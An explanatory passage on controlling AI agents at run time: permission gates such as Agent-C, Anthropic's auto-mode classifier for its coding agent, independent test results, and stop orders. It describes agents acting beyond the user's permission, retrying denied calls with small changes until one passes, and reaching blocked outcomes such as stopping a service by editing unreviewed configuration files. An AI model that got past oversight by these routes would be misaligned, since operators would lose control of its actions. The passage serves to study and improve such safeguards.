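A gate can also leave an agent's task half done. Suppose a customer wants to swap a camera on order for a newer model. The agent cancels the old order, which the rules allow, and then tries to place the new one with a payment method the rules forbid. The gate blocks the second call. The agent has broken no rule, but the customer now has no camera on order.

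Agent-C partly addresses this. It lets a developer write a rule that one call must follow another, like rule E. Agent-C allows the payment because a confirmation could still follow, and when the model tries to end the conversation, the solver checks whether a required call is missing. If the confirmation is missing, the run ends in an error state, but the payment has already gone through. The proof that Agent-C's runs comply covers only runs that end normally. For rule E, the 100% guarantee is therefore reduced to detecting a violation after the payment, which is the most any gate that cannot hold payments back can do under Ray's theorem.

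To avoid half-finished tasks, the shop can check every step before running the first, or hold back irreversible steps until the rest have succeeded, as Mohammadi and colleagues do. Both methods require the agent to commit to a plan early, which is difficult when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

Some agents keep trying after a denial, either repeating the same call or changing it slightly until a version passes. Each attempt lengthens the conversation and uses computation, which Sah calls the "verifier tax". If the judge is fallible, each attempt also gives it another chance to allow a call it should deny. The gate therefore needs a limit on denials and a useful fallback when the agent reaches that limit. Agent-C's error message ends only the current step, and the agent can then start a new series of attempts. In Kamath and colleagues' adversarial cases, the agent could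 also transfer the customer to a human, and it did so when no permitted action was left.

### A permission classifier in daily use

Auto mode, the classifier that reviews actions by Anthropic's coding agent, is an example of such a gate at scale. Previously, the agent asked for approval before every file change and command, and some developers turned the checks off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably safe, but a person who approves nearly everything may no longer be reading the requests.

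The classifier's default rules depend on where an action takes effect. Some of the defaults, as Anthropic documents them, are:

- **Allowed:** sending changes to the project that the agent is working in, including its main branch.
- **Judged case by case:** sending changes to a branch whose name suggests that it feeds a live service, such as "production".
- **Blocked:** overwriting a project's shared history, or including a password or key in a change.
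- **Blocked until the developer lists the destination as trusted:** sending code to the company's other projects, or writing to its cloud storage.

A developer can add a rule that makes the agent ask a person before running certain types of command, whatever the classifier concludes about the particular case. This approach works best when such requests are rare. Hyrax, in an account of Anthropic's data, notes that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may therefore be more useful reviewing a whole plan than each step.

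*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the limits of the permission are not. A user might ask the agent to clean up old branches, for instance, without saying which ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts for 253 actions by an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
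|---|---|---|
| 142 actions beyond the user's permission | 27 | 115 (misses) |
| 111 permitted actions | 22 (false alarms) | 89 |

The miss rate in this test is 81% and the false-alarm rate is 20%, compared with 17% and 0.4% in Anthropic's own test. Much of the gap arises because this test contains only ambiguous requests, which also makes its labels debatable. Another Claude model assigned the labels, with human checks.

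Besides the misses caused by ambiguity, the classifier missed some unauthorised changes because the agent made them by editing files, which the classifier did not review. A more accurate classifier would still have missed these changes. For example, an agent that may not run a command to stop a service can sometimes stop it by changing a configuration file.

### Stop orders

A stop order halts an agent that is already running. Even if the order takes effect 35 seconds after somebody gives it, deciding to give it can take much longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that rules OpenAI announced in August 2026 give staff 30 minutes to establish that a security alert is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company halts the process.

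An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds can make seven more calls in 35 seconds and 360 in half an hour. A gate acts before each call, while a stop order prevents only calls made after it takes effect. For the shop, a stop order could limit a series of fraudulent refunds, but it could not prevent the first one or recall an email containing a customer's address.

A gate protects only against actions that pass through it, as the unreviewed file edits show, whereas a stop order cuts off the model's output, so the agent can make no further calls of any kind, including kinds that nobody thought to check. But a stop order does not stop a program the agent has already started on another machine, and it may leave a task half done. Operators then have to find out what the agent changed and which steps remain.
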